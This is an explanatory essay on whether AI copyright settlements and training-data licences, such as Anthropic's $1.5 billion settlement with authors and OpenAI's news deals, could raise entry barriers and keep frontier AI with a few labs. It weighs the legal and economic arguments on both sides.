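# Could settlements and licensing deals between AI developers and rights holders entrench a few frontier labs?

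## How AI developers came to pay for copyrighted data

In AI licensing deals and copyright settlements, a company that trains AI models pays the owners of books, news articles, music or other protected works. There was hardly a market for these agreements in 2022, but by December 2026 newspapers, record companies and authors had all signed some. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had agreed to the largest known one, paying $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had taken from pirate websites. Much of the public debate is about whether such sums are fair to the owners, while a smaller debate, mostly among copyright and antitrust scholars, is about companies that have not yet paid anyone or do not yet exist. If companies must pay before they train, fewer may try, and the most capable systems may stay with a handful of frontier developers, the firms that train models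 at or near the highest capability of the day.

### Why training raises a copyright question

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, over and over, while a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. The developer needs the text for this, so it downloads or scans the works, cleans and stores them, and runs the copies through training. Afterwards the model rarely reproduces any one work. But copyright covers the act of copying itself, and nobody in the lawsuits disputes that developers make internal copies on a vast scale. The law professors Lemley and Noti-Victor, writing for the website ProMarket in 2025, put the number of works behind one language model at billions, perhaps tens of billions. (Lemley was then also representing Anthropic and Stability AI, a maker of image models, in some of the cases.)

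Developers therefore rest their defence on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors together: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it was copied, and how the copying affects the work's market or value. The parties in AI cases mostly dispute the first and last factors. The dispute over purpose is whether training is "transformative", meaning that it puts the work to a new use instead of substituting for it. Hendrix (2026) summarises the two positions in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that training is transformative because models "learn" from works rather than reproduce them, while the publishers suing them see it as unlicensed copying that yields competing products.

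Market effect, the fourth fair use factor, used to mean lost sales. Lemley and Noti-Victor explain that courts increasingly also count the licence fees an owner would have earned, if a market in which developers pay owners for this kind of use exists or is developing. A contract between one developer and one newspaper can therefore be used as evidence against a different developer. Much of the argument about entrenchment is based on this rule.

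### What a developer stands to lose

American law lets a copyright owner who wins an infringement suit take statutory damages instead of proving actual loss. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2025), Congress set the range at $750 to $30,000 per work, and a court may award up to $150,000 per work if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful. The total depends on the number of works infringed, regardless of how many copies the infringer made of each. Samuelson and Wheatland, in a law review article on these awards, call the United States an outlier for giving owners this choice and find that the law offers little guidance on where in the range an award should fall.

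For one author with one book, even the maximum is modest next to the cost of suing a technology company. A class action changes the sums. It lets a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in a defined group, once a judge certifies that the group's claims belong together. The thriller novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in this way in 2024, and the case came to cover more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The multiplication is short:

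- 482,000 × $750 = about $360 million, the ordinary minimum
- 482,000 × $30,000 = about $14.5 billion, the ordinary maximum
- 482,000 × $150,000 = about $72 billion, the maximum for wilful infringement

Given those figures, the damages a defendant would owe if it lost could vary by a factor of 200. Anthropic settled for roughly $3,000 a book, which is four times the minimum and one-fiftieth of the maximum for wilful infringement. Even at the $750 minimum, damages for billions of training works would exceed a trillion dollars. Lemley and Noti-Victor make the same calculation but consider that outcome essentially impossible. It would require owners to have registered every work with the Copyright Office before the infringement began, and they have registered far fewer.

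Class members can opt out of the case and keep their own right to sue. Those who stay in are bound by the result. If the case ends in a class settlement, they get a share of the money and give up the claims listed in a clause called the release. The release protects the payer from suits over the conduct it describes, typically things the payer has already done. People often confuse a release with a licence, which is permission to use a work in future on agreed terms, but a developer can buy either without the other.

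### Three kinds of agreement

Some copyright owners license their work to an AI developer without having sued it. Lemley and Noti-Victor give the example of Amazon's agreement with The New York Times. No judge reviews these contracts, and the parties often keep the terms confidential. The threat of a lawsuit may still influence the bargaining, so the deals may not be entirely voluntary.

Other owners sue first and then settle privately, with a licence or other commercial arrangement as part of the settlement. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the Brazilian newspaper Folha had ended its suit against OpenAI with a commercial deal. Suno, which makes an AI music generator, settled with Warner Music Group and by September 2026 was training on licensed music, according to *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026). A private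 settlement binds only those who sign it, and the court ordinarily closes the case without reviewing the terms.

A class settlement binds people who never signed it, so a judge must approve it. Under Rule 23(e), part of the federal rule on class actions, the judge must find the deal fair, reasonable and adequate, and class members may object. Anthropic's settlement with authors went through this process, and no other AI copyright deal of its size is known to have done so. Most of the money in AI copyright deals is paid under contracts that no court has examined, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what developers are getting for it.

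### From the first lawsuits to late 2026

The oldest case dates from 2020, when Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had allegedly used Westlaw's summaries of points of law to train a competing search engine. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Ross shut its platform in 2021 and cited the cost of the litigation. Ross was the first entrant that this kind of suit helped to close, and it had not lost on any point of law at the time.

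Lawsuits over generative AI, which produces text, images or music, began in 2022. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. Bartz sued Anthropic in 2024. In April 2025, a dozen of the cases against OpenAI went to a single judge, Sidney Stein, in Manhattan.

In May 2025 the US Copyright Office said that some uses of copyrighted works in AI training may qualify as fair use and others may not. A month later, two federal judges in California issued the first rulings on whether training generative AI is fair use, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both developers won on training, but each judge ruled only on the record in that case, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses. William Alsup, the judge in *Bartz*, also held that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions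 of books from pirate sites. Anthropic settled while that claim was still pending. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025, and his successor on the case, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on July 20, 2026.

The settlement covered only books. In August 2026 the music publishers Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic in multi-billion dollar lawsuit* (2026) describes the suit as a claim for billions. On September 29 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the ruling against Ross. It was the first appellate decision on AI training, though the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

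The parties in the OpenAI litigation asked Stein that same month to decide fair use without a trial. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the news publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works and that the US government has filed in support of fair use. On November 6, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders to the case but had not yet ruled on fair use. Copyright owners filed eight more AI copyright suits in November, according to Harfield (2026) in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, a digest from the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders.

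### Who is at the frontier

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download and run come from Chinese labs and are some months behind.

The group of leading labs has changed before. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, published in November 2024, the economists Korinek and Vipra listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as the top four. A year earlier they had described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had no equal, but since then 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which they took as a sign that the market was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". They also found large economies of scale that might concentrate the industry later. This burst of entry came when developers could still train mostly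 without paying for data. It is therefore good evidence that money and talent could get a lab to the frontier in 2024, but weaker evidence about an entrant that has to settle with publishers first.

### What counts as an entry barrier

Economists have never agreed on what counts as a barrier to entry. Joe Bain, who coined the term in the 1950s, later defined it as "some source of disadvantage to potential entrants as compared with established firms". George Stigler countered in 1968 that only a cost that newcomers bear and incumbents do not should count. *What is a barrier to entry?* (McAfee, Mialon and Williams, 2004) compares seven definitions and tries to resolve the confusion, much of it about large capital requirements. Bain counted the need to raise a lot of money as a barrier, while Stigler counted it only if incumbents never had to raise it.

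If every developer, old and new, pays the same fee for the same copyrighted data, Stigler would see no barrier to entry, while Bain might, if the fee is harder on a firm with no revenue. If the incumbents instead trained on free copies, built their businesses, and started paying afterwards, a newcomer who must pay from the outset bears a cost that they escaped at the same stage. That may be a barrier even by Stigler's test. Or perhaps a settlement just means that the incumbents pay the same fee later. The Anthropic payment could be described either way, and I suspect no definition will determine which description is right.

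American courts have mostly followed Bain. The U.S. delegation to the OECD's *Roundtable on Barriers to Entry* (2005) quotes several of their definitions. One, from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and its neighbours, accepts either Bain's idea or Stigler's. In this broad sense, an entry barrier is a cost or obstacle that makes it harder for a new firm to compete with firms already in a market. The delegation also shows how a rule that applies equally to everyone can have unequal effects. Some states wanted to let only lawyers supervise the closing of a house sale, which would have kept out the cheaper non-lawyers who were the most likely new competitors. The economist Dennis Carlton, whom the delegation cites with approval, would drop the definitions and study how an industry will behave over the next several years. That approach is probably better for AI, though it is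 also harder to carry out.

Settlements and licences could make entry so much harder that frontier AI stays with a few firms. People disagree about whether they will, partly because the law is unsettled. If training is fair use, developers are paying for something they could have had for free, and Lemley and Noti-Victor suspect that they do so partly because the payments burden smaller rivals. If training is not fair use, any newcomer would owe the same payments anyway. Scholars also dispute how far one firm's deal binds other firms. Sag, a law professor, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed in the OpenAI litigation, that licences which buy access or avoid a lawsuit do not establish a broader market. Motive is even harder to establish. Lemley and Noti-Victor concede that a firm might sign the same contract merely to escape an uncertain lawsuit, with the harm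 to its competitors an incidental benefit.

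## The argument that paying rights holders keeps rivals out

Developers who say that training is fair use have a reason not to buy licences, because rights holders can cite each purchase in other cases as evidence of a licensing market. Yet OpenAI and other large developers have kept buying licences, often from owners who had not sued them. In *Anticompetitive Acquiescence*, Lemley and Noti-Victor (2026) ask why a company would weaken its own defence this way.

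Lemley and Noti-Victor accept that AI developers buy licences partly to avoid lawsuits they might lose, but doubt that this is the whole explanation. The same companies are fighting dozens of other suits with potentially much more money at stake, and each licence covers only a small part of the material needed for a model. A developer that signs removes a small risk but may increase a larger one. Lemley and Noti-Victor suspect that some developers sign anyway because the deals hurt their competitors more than themselves. They call accepting an avoidable payment or rule for this reason "anticompetitive acquiescence".

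### From one firm's licence to another firm's costs

Lemley and Noti-Victor argue that if OpenAI pays several news publishers for training data, a judge in a later case is less likely to excuse a developer who trained without paying. A new developer must then either pay before it trains or take a bigger legal risk. OpenAI, Google and Meta can afford the fees, but a start-up may not be able to, and it may never train a model.

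The incumbents also had an advantage in timing, because they "trained without having to pay". Lemley and Noti-Victor argue that even if a settlement makes an incumbent pay for past training, it can do so out of an established business and keep running its existing models in the meantime. They also expect rights holders who are eager to settle to accept less from an incumbent than they would charge a newcomer.

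Even if two companies owe the same amount, the one that pays later has the smaller burden. Suppose a start-up's investors want a return of 30% a year. For them, paying $100 million today is equivalent to paying about $286 million in four years. The newcomer also has to pay before it knows whether its model will work, whereas the incumbent already knows when it pays.

### The economics of raising rivals' costs

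The underlying idea, which predates AI, is that a firm can gain an advantage by raising its rivals' costs by more than its own. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply to drive competitors out and hopes to recover its losses later. A large firm that cuts its prices can lose more than its small victim, because it sells more. If it raises the victim's costs instead, it can profit at once, even if the victim stays in business. The strategy is profitable if the price the firm can charge for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost.

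Salop and Scheffman cite the *Pennington* case, in which large coal producers and a union had agreed on wages for the whole industry. Although every producer paid the same wages, the economist Oliver Williamson argued that the agreement hurt small producers more, because they used more labour per ton of coal than the large ones, which relied on machines. Licence fees could have a similar effect if they make up a larger share of a small developer's costs than of a large one's.

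In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) extended the idea to contracts between a firm and its suppliers. The aluminium maker Alcoa, for example, reportedly paid power companies to promise not to supply other aluminium producers, even though it bought no electricity from them. To decide whether such a contract harms competition, they ask whether it unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs and, if so, whether this lets the firm charge more than a competitive price. They expected few complaints to pass both tests. Doubling an input's price from $1 to $2, for instance, hardly matters if the other inputs cost $1,000.

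An ordinary training licence does not fit this theory neatly. A publisher that sells its archive to OpenAI can still sell it to a start-up, because training on the archive does not use it up. Alcoa's suppliers, by contrast, had promised not to sell to other buyers. Lemley and Noti-Victor's argument relies on a change in the law, rather than such a promise, to keep rivals out, so it depends on how strongly one firm's licence influences a later judge's ruling.

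The theory fits well in another respect. A developer pays for most training data before it has any customers, and the fee does not rise with the number of answers the model gives. Krattenmaker and Salop explain that a fixed cost of this kind has little immediate effect on the prices of firms already in the market. But a firm deciding whether to enter must consider every cost, since it can avoid them all by staying out. If licence fees reduce competition, they probably do so mainly by stopping new firms from starting, which would be hard to observe.

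### Earlier cases in music

The clearest evidence that a large buyer has used a licence against smaller ones comes from internet radio. Around 2002, US regulators had to set the fee that stations would pay to play recordings. The fee was supposed to match what a willing buyer and seller would agree to, so the regulators looked at existing contracts. As Lemley and Noti-Victor recount, the regulators discarded most of them because they believed the record companies had signed them to influence the official rate. They relied on a single deal, between Yahoo and the record industry's trade association. Mark Cuban, who had worked on it for Yahoo, later said that it "was designed so that there would be less competition". Small stations could survive only by paying a percentage of their revenue, but the deal did not set fees that way. The resulting rate was so hard on them that Congress suspended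 it.

Participants rarely admit to such a motive. But unlike the regulators, a judge deciding on fair use has no duty to copy private bargains.

Lemley and Noti-Victor's other music example is less clear. The first streaming services agreed to pay for a song twice, once for performing it and once for reproducing it, although the law may not have required the second payment. Spotify questioned the need for it in court in 2017, angered much of the industry and dropped the argument. Congress then wrote the double payment into the Music Modernization Act. Lemley and Noti-Victor think this probably helps explain why few new streaming services have succeeded since. But they admit that they cannot easily tell whether the arrangement raised the total that services pay, and new services had other reasons to struggle against Apple, Google and Amazon.

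### Exclusive deals and fixed costs

A licence can also keep rivals out without any change in the law, if the owner agrees not to license the material to anyone else. The law professor García worries most about this, arguing that archives of human writing from before about 2022 are becoming more valuable as AI-generated text fills the internet, because models trained mostly on other models' output may get worse. The leading developers are buying access to these archives, creating what García calls "data moats". OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, is reportedly worth $250 million over five years. A start-up cannot bid that much, nor can it offer a publisher early access to a leading AI system as part of the deal. García adds that fair use is not much help to a start-up either, because the company might have to spend years in court to establish the defence.

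García illustrates a "digital enclosure loop" with a hypothetical streaming company that makes exclusive shows and collects data on the people who watch them. Its AI partner trains on both the shows and the data, and the improved recommendations bring in more viewers, who supply more data. The example applies more to streaming than to general-purpose models.

It is less clear how many of the actual deals are exclusive. García calls them exclusive but describes the News Corp agreement as giving OpenAI "privileged access", which could mean much less. If the publisher can still license its archive to others, the price is an obstacle for a start-up, but the deal does not shut it out. Still, Jing (2026), in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, rejects the acquiescence theory but agrees that exclusive licences could do lasting harm. Jing, who investigated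 the AI industry for the Federal Trade Commission, points out that an exclusive deal locks competitors out whatever judges decide about fair use.

The economist Peukert sees similar effects even in deals that are open to everyone. A developer needs specialists to negotiate a large licence, audit it and fit the data into its systems. Much of this cost is the same whatever the developer's size, so it weighs more on small developers. Volume discounts and early access can also favour the largest buyers. One round of licences is not enough either, because data goes out of date. In a field experiment on news recommendations, Peukert and colleagues found that personalisation stopped increasing clicks after a day and a half without fresh data about the user. Reading habits change much faster than most of what a language model learns, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a developer would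 have to renew its licences.

The largest publishers can negotiate with AI companies, while independent journalists, artists and small forums mostly cannot. Peukert expects a "dual consolidation", with fewer large sellers of content and fewer large buyers. Users would pay more for AI, and the surviving publishers might earn less for their licences because fewer developers would be bidding. If Peukert is right, some owners who now welcome these deals will regret them. Peukert prefers licensing open to all developers, and discloses membership of two German collecting societies and research support from Google and news organisations.

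### When a developer would sign

A simple condition brings these motives together. A developer signs a licence when

L < V + R + pD

L is the fee. V is what the data is worth to the developer, for example because it is cleaner or more up to date than data the developer could collect itself. R is the dollar value of the litigation risk that the licence removes. The last term is the value of deterrence, where p is the added chance that the deal keeps an entrant out and D is the profit the developer would have lost to that entrant.

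R has to be net of any increase in the developer's expected losses in other cases. Suppose a licence removes $30 million of expected losses to one publisher but makes the developer one percentage point more likely to lose other cases worth $2 billion. The second effect adds $20 million of expected losses, so R is only $10 million. Lemley and Noti-Victor's puzzle arises because R may be this small, or even negative.

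In an invented example, three developers can each buy a licence for $100 million. Each thinks that signing would raise the chance of deterring an entrant by two percentage points. The entrant would cost the developer $1 billion, so the expected gain from deterrence (pD) is $20 million.

| Developer | V | R | pD | Total | Signs at $100m? | Would sign without pD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 20 | 140 | Yes | Yes |
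| B | 60 | 25 | 20 | 105 | Yes | No |
| C | 60 | 10 | 20 | 90 | No | No |

A and B sign the same contract for the same fee. A would have bought the data anyway and also gets the deterrence, while B would not have signed without it. An outsider cannot tell from the contracts which developer needed the deterrence without knowing V and R, which the developers themselves can only estimate. A high fee does not prove that deterrence was the motive either, because a publisher that bargains well might get $115 million from A, more than B would ever pay, without A considering entrants at all.

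A fee that is small for an incumbent can deter investors from funding a small entrant. Suppose investors would put up $400 million for a 15% chance of building a company worth $3 billion. The expected value is $450 million, which is $50 million more than they would invest. An unavoidable fee of $100 million would turn that expected gain into an expected loss of $50 million, so they would not invest. The same fee would be 0.5% of a year's revenue for an incumbent that takes in $20 billion annually.

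The investors could skip the licence and risk being sued, which makes sense as long as they expect lawsuits to cost less than $50 million. If the incumbents' licences weaken the fair use defence, that expected cost rises and may exceed $50 million, even if no owner ever sues. Lemley and Noti-Victor call this raising rivals' risk.

The example assumes that the owner charges everyone the same price. The owner can copy an archive for almost nothing and might prefer $20 million from a start-up to no sale. At that price, the start-up's project would be worth $30 million more than it costs. But the owner might refuse, fearing that the large developers would demand the same discount.

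### Who pays for deterrence, and who gets it

If one incumbent's licensing deal keeps a new developer out, the other incumbents benefit without paying. Suppose entry would cost each of four incumbents $1 billion. A deal that raises the chance of deterring entry by two percentage points is worth $80 million to the group but only $20 million to the firm that signs it. Each incumbent would therefore do best to let another firm buy the licence.

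Lemley and Noti-Victor use the same reasoning about patents. A company that gets a bad patent struck down bears the whole cost of the lawsuit but shares the benefit with its competitors, so it often settles instead. This reasoning works against their argument about AI licences, because a precedent that keeps newcomers out benefits all the incumbents, and none of them wants to pay for it alone.

Krattenmaker and Salop use a worked example, based on a dispute between two appliance stores, to show how a firm's gain from excluding a rival depends on its size. One store pays suppliers $650 to stop selling to the other and can then charge $45 more for each appliance. It gains $3,400 if it has 90% of the market and sells 90 appliances, but loses $200 if it has half the market and sells 10. Deterrence would therefore be a strong motive for a developer that dominated AI, but it is probably a weaker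 one while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all at the frontier. It could still decide a close case, as it does for Developer B, which needs only another $15 million to make the licence worthwhile.

The motive should also weaken as deals accumulate. The first licence for news may have helped to create a market, but the fortieth adds little evidence that one exists, so p is close to zero. A first deal for another kind of work, such as film or sheet music, could matter more. On this reasoning, acquiescence explains the earliest agreements better than it explains most current ones.

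The chance of deterrence also depends on whether owners would sue an entrant. Jing thinks they usually would not. Suing a four-person start-up costs about as much as suing a developer worth $100 billion, but the start-up would go bankrupt before it paid a large judgment. Patent owners who do not make products follow this pattern. In research that Jing cites, they were about twice as likely to sue a company with much more cash than average (one standard deviation more). The defendants in the generative AI cases are also mostly rich. Jing argues that if investors understand this, a ruling that a licensing market exists should not frighten them much.

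Jing's argument is stronger for small AI companies in general than for those that could reach the frontier. An entrant that wants to train a leading model has to raise billions of dollars, and by then it is worth suing. Jing's list of defendants includes Midjourney, Suno and Udio, which are far smaller than Google. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, which was smaller still. Jing adds that judges will set any precedent in cases against large companies, but rights holders can then cite that precedent against anyone, including start-ups.

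Lemley and Noti-Victor claim less about motive than the name of their theory suggests. They concede that it is "hard to attribute anticompetitive intent" to the AI licences, whatever the effects. Lemley has an interest in how judges treat these deals. His clients Anthropic and Stability AI, and his former client Meta, would benefit if judges gave the licences little weight in fair use cases, as he and Noti-Victor recommend. Noti-Victor reports no conflict. The theory is unflattering to Lemley's clients, though, because it implies that large developers may be shutting others out.

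A term that is worth something to the developer only because of its effect on competitors would be better evidence of motive. Lemley and Noti-Victor find such terms in other fields, as when a company that has won a lawsuit agrees to ask the judge to erase the ruling so that its competitors cannot rely on it. In an AI licence, the equivalent might be a publisher's promise never to offer a newcomer a lower price. This promise adds nothing to V or R, so a developer would pay for it only if it valued the harm to others. Most of these contracts are confidential, so nobody outside the companies knows how many contain such a promise.

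## The argument that these deals are ordinary bargains

Lemley and Noti-Victor are suspicious of AI licences because the developers seem to be paying for something they might get for free. The payments could be innocent if the developers doubt they can get it for free, or if they are also buying something else.

### Paying to avoid uncertainty

In *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, the law professor Gibson (2007) described the same puzzle fifteen years before ChatGPT. Gibson argued that people who use protected works often buy licences they do not need, because they cannot easily predict whether a court would find them liable and the penalties are severe.

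Suppose a developer thinks it has a 10% chance of losing a publisher's lawsuit and would then owe $1 billion. Its expected loss is $100 million, and if it cared only about the average outcome, it would pay no more than that to remove the risk. But if a $1 billion judgment would bankrupt the developer, it might pay $130 million. It would pay the extra $30 million to avoid the risk of bankruptcy, even if it had no competitors.

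Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, made a simpler version of this point at a panel described in the National Press Foundation's *Navigating Copyright and the Future of Media in the Age of AI* (2026). Barnett took the deals as a sign that developers are not very confident of winning their lawsuits. (The Copyright Alliance, which wants developers to pay, co-sponsored the event.)

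Risk aversion explains some developers' behaviour better than others'. OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to keep funding them, and a large judgment might scare investors away. Google and Amazon could more easily afford such a judgment. A single licence also does little to protect a developer from ruin while other lawsuits continue.

There is also some evidence that developers do not want many more licences. In comments to the White House, the Authors Guild (2025) said it understood that the big AI companies had turned down most of the licences recently offered to them. If licences were a cheap way to keep newcomers out, the companies should have accepted more of them. Publishers Weekly's *Publishers Prepare for Battle with Big Tech over AI* reports Barnett's view that the companies are trying to bring the cost of content down to zero. They are also asking courts to rule that training is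 fair use, which would free newcomers from paying too. Still, this may only show that developers value free data more than keeping newcomers out. They could be signing a few licences in case they lose in court.

Licences bought out of caution also help to establish a licensing market, and so broaden copyright. Gibson (2020), in *Rights Accretion Redux*, calls this expansion of rights "mostly inadvertent". On that explanation the developers were not scheming, but a start-up's fair use defence is just as weak if the incumbents weakened it by accident. The explanation also does not rule out deliberate expansion. Gibson (2007), in *Accidental Rights*, considered how a company such as Google might manipulate the process.

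### Buying what fair use does not provide

Fair use protects a developer that has copied a work, but it does not require the owner to supply it. Publishers put articles behind paywalls, and the Authors Guild points out that the main e-book shops use security that prevents scraping. A licence can give the developer access to this material in clean, well-labelled files.

Access explains news deals better than book deals. A developer can buy a printed book and scan it, and Judge Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books it had obtained this way was fair use. A developer cannot buy newspapers before they are published, and scanning back issues is a poor substitute for a publisher's database.

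Many developers also want to use works after training. If someone asks a chatbot about this morning's election results, the model cannot have learned them in training, which ended months earlier. The system therefore searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant ones to the model, which uses them to write an answer, a process called retrieval-augmented generation. The answer may quote or summarise a news article, which gives the user less reason to read the original.

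Copyright owners sell separate licences for different AI uses. The Copyright Alliance's *Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a submission to the White House, lists training and retrieval as two uses that the group's members license. According to *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026), the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences on behalf of many publishers, added rights to reuse works with AI to its standard licence in 2024 and announced a separate licence for training in 2025. The paper also describes a December 2025 deal in which Disney let OpenAI's users generate images and videos of more than 200 Disney characters. Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI at the same time. That licence covered the model's outputs, which are much harder to defend as fair use than training.

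Two decisions of the federal appeals court in New York show why the difference between training on a work and showing it to users matters. In 2015 the court let Google copy millions of books to make them searchable, partly because Google showed users only snippets. In 2018 it ruled against TVEyes, a service that let customers search television broadcasts and download clips. A developer could therefore be confident that it may train on an article for free and still expect to pay for showing parts of it to users. When it buys a licence for retrieval or display, it is probably paying for a right it would not otherwise have.

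The puzzle is then smaller than it looks, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. One contract often covers several uses. Suppose a developer pays a publisher $50 million but would have paid $45 million for retrieval alone. It is paying only $5 million for permission to train. If the contract does not divide the price, the publisher may later present the whole $50 million as evidence of what training data is worth. At the National Press Foundation's panel, Sara Guaglione of the trade publication Digiday urged reporters to ask whether publishers know how developers use their content.

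Retrieval licences are also easier on newcomers if the fee depends on use rather than being a lump sum, because a start-up with few customers would then pay little. Licences to train on pages that anyone can already read on the web still need explaining, because they give the developer neither new access nor the right to display anything.

### Barnett's case for stronger copyright

Even if both parties to a licence have innocent motives, the next developer may not be able to afford one. Barnett does not think entry is the main problem. In a 2026 article, he examines the stages of the AI industry, from chips and cloud computing to models and finished products, and finds none at which everyone depends on a single supplier. By August 2025, investors had put an estimated $98.7 billion into independent developers of general-purpose models. From this he infers that the need for capital does not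 prevent entry.

Large technology companies supplied some of this money, which worries many regulators. Barnett argues that such partnerships make entry easier. Microsoft gave OpenAI computing power that OpenAI would otherwise have had to build or buy, and Amazon did the same for Anthropic. The agreements are typically non-exclusive, so the developers can also work with the partner's competitors. Barnett adds that leading technology companies have often lost their lead quickly. Nokia's Symbian software ran on 37% of the world's smartphones in early 2009 and 4% five years later. Freely available models also threaten the leaders because other firms can build on them, as the Chinese lab DeepSeek did with models from Meta and Alibaba.

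Barnett therefore sees little reason for antitrust action, and thinks weak copyright is the more likely cause of market failure. Small owners often cannot afford to negotiate or sue. If developers can copy their work for free, investors will pay for less of it, and AI developers will eventually have less good material to train on. Barnett wants judges or Congress to make copyright easier to enforce, and expects private organisations to then sell licences for many owners at once, as ASCAP and BMI do for songwriters. He would also protect developers from opportunistic lawsuits over statutory damages if they try in good faith to buy licences. That might help start-ups most, since they are the least able to survive such a suit.

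The two halves of this argument are hard to reconcile, because Barnett recommends that developers pay but says the industry grew up amid "widespread infringement". His evidence of active entry therefore cannot show how many developers would have entered if they had had to pay, a weakness it shares with Korinek and Vipra's evidence. His antitrust analysis concerns investments and partnerships, not data licences. The $98.7 billion went to companies that managed to raise money, so the total does not show how many failed to.

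Barnett could reply that licence fees are too small to matter. In an earlier Bloomberg Law article, *AI Ecosystem Poses IP Risk and Antitrust Considerations* (2024), he accepted that entry barriers are "substantially higher" for large models than for products built on them, mostly because of the cost of chips and cloud computing. If those costs already determine who can enter, licences may change little. But an extra fee can still matter to an investor who is close to saying no, as in the previous section's example.

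### Whether data holds entrants back

Another defence depends less on copyright policy. Abbott and Marar, then both at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argue in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) that developers have plenty of ways to get data. They can download free collections such as Common Crawl, which includes data from 50 billion web pages. They can also scrape the web themselves, buy data from brokers or license it from copyright owners, who have a reason to sell to both large and small developers.

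Abbott and Marar also argue that data rarely determines which company wins. Google had far more information about its users than OpenAI did, yet OpenAI built the most popular chatbot. Similarly, Google overtook Yahoo in search, and TikTok grew up alongside a much larger Instagram. Additional data becomes less useful as a collection grows, while the cost of cleaning it rises. For a specialised product, a small, well-chosen dataset can be better than a large one. Developers can also add synthetic data, which is computer-generated to resemble real examples, although relying on it too heavily makes a model worse.

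This is good evidence against the idea that Google's private data makes it unbeatable. It is much weaker evidence about licensing, because OpenAI and Google could both copy the same public web pages. A newcomer might lose that option if courts required payment, since authors usually still own the copyright to pages that are free to download from Common Crawl.

Abbott and Marar call the market "fiercely competitive", but their own figures are mixed. In December 2025, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, both based on OpenAI's models, together accounted for 73.9% of chatbot use. Their combined share had fallen slightly over the previous three months, and some smaller products had been growing faster than ChatGPT.

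Their argument also depends partly on how they define an entry barrier. They would count a cost as a barrier only if it delays or hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than government intervention would. A licence fee could therefore keep out every start-up without being a barrier, provided that the available remedies were worse for consumers. This is a reasonable test for whether a regulator should act, but not for whether fewer firms would enter.

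Abbott and Marar's strongest evidence on small firms supports the other side. They argue that the EU's 2018 privacy law increased concentration because complying with it has high fixed costs, which large companies can spread over more customers. Licensing has high fixed costs too, as Peukert points out, so compulsory payment might favour large developers in the same way.

### Paying for books as for electricity

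Copyright owners make a moral argument as well as an economic one. The Authors Guild argues that AI companies should pay authors, just as they pay for electricity, data centres and programmers. Full-time authors in the United States earned a median of just over $20,000 from writing in 2022, and Anthropic was worth $183 billion when the Guild filed its comments. The Guild argues that authors are subsidising the company if it may copy their books without paying. The Copyright Alliance likewise calls licensing part of the "cost of doing business", along with chips and cloud computing.

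The Guild wants developers to license only work that professionals produce for sale, such as books and journalism, which is a narrower demand than its critics sometimes assume. Developers could keep using most social media posts, comments and company websites without paying. A newcomer would therefore pay much less than if it had to find and pay the owner of every page.

The Copyright Alliance also says that many small and medium-sized AI companies have built their businesses on licences. This may be the most useful evidence on the owners' side, because these firms entered the market while paying for licences. Barnett cites Bria, whose image-generation tools are based on licensed pictures. But a company can succeed with a few good image collections and still be far from training a general-purpose model, and the Alliance does not say how many of its examples have tried to train one.

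The comparison with electricity shows that a payment can be legitimate, but not that it is harmless to competition. Chips are also an ordinary business cost, and they are Barnett's main example of what makes the market for large models hard to enter. Supplying a book to another customer adds almost no cost, unlike supplying electricity, so the book's price depends mainly on bargaining power and on what the law requires. Today's leading developers also paid for electricity from the beginning, but mostly did not pay for books.

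The Guild adds that licences would cost AI companies very little compared with data centres. The historian Cohen makes the same comparison in a piece on the Anthropic settlement in the newsletter *Humane Ingenuity*, but sees the payments as a price of entry that will keep challengers out. Both could be right, since they have different companies in mind. The fairness argument does not depend on who is right, because people might reasonably want authors to be paid even if that left fewer AI developers.

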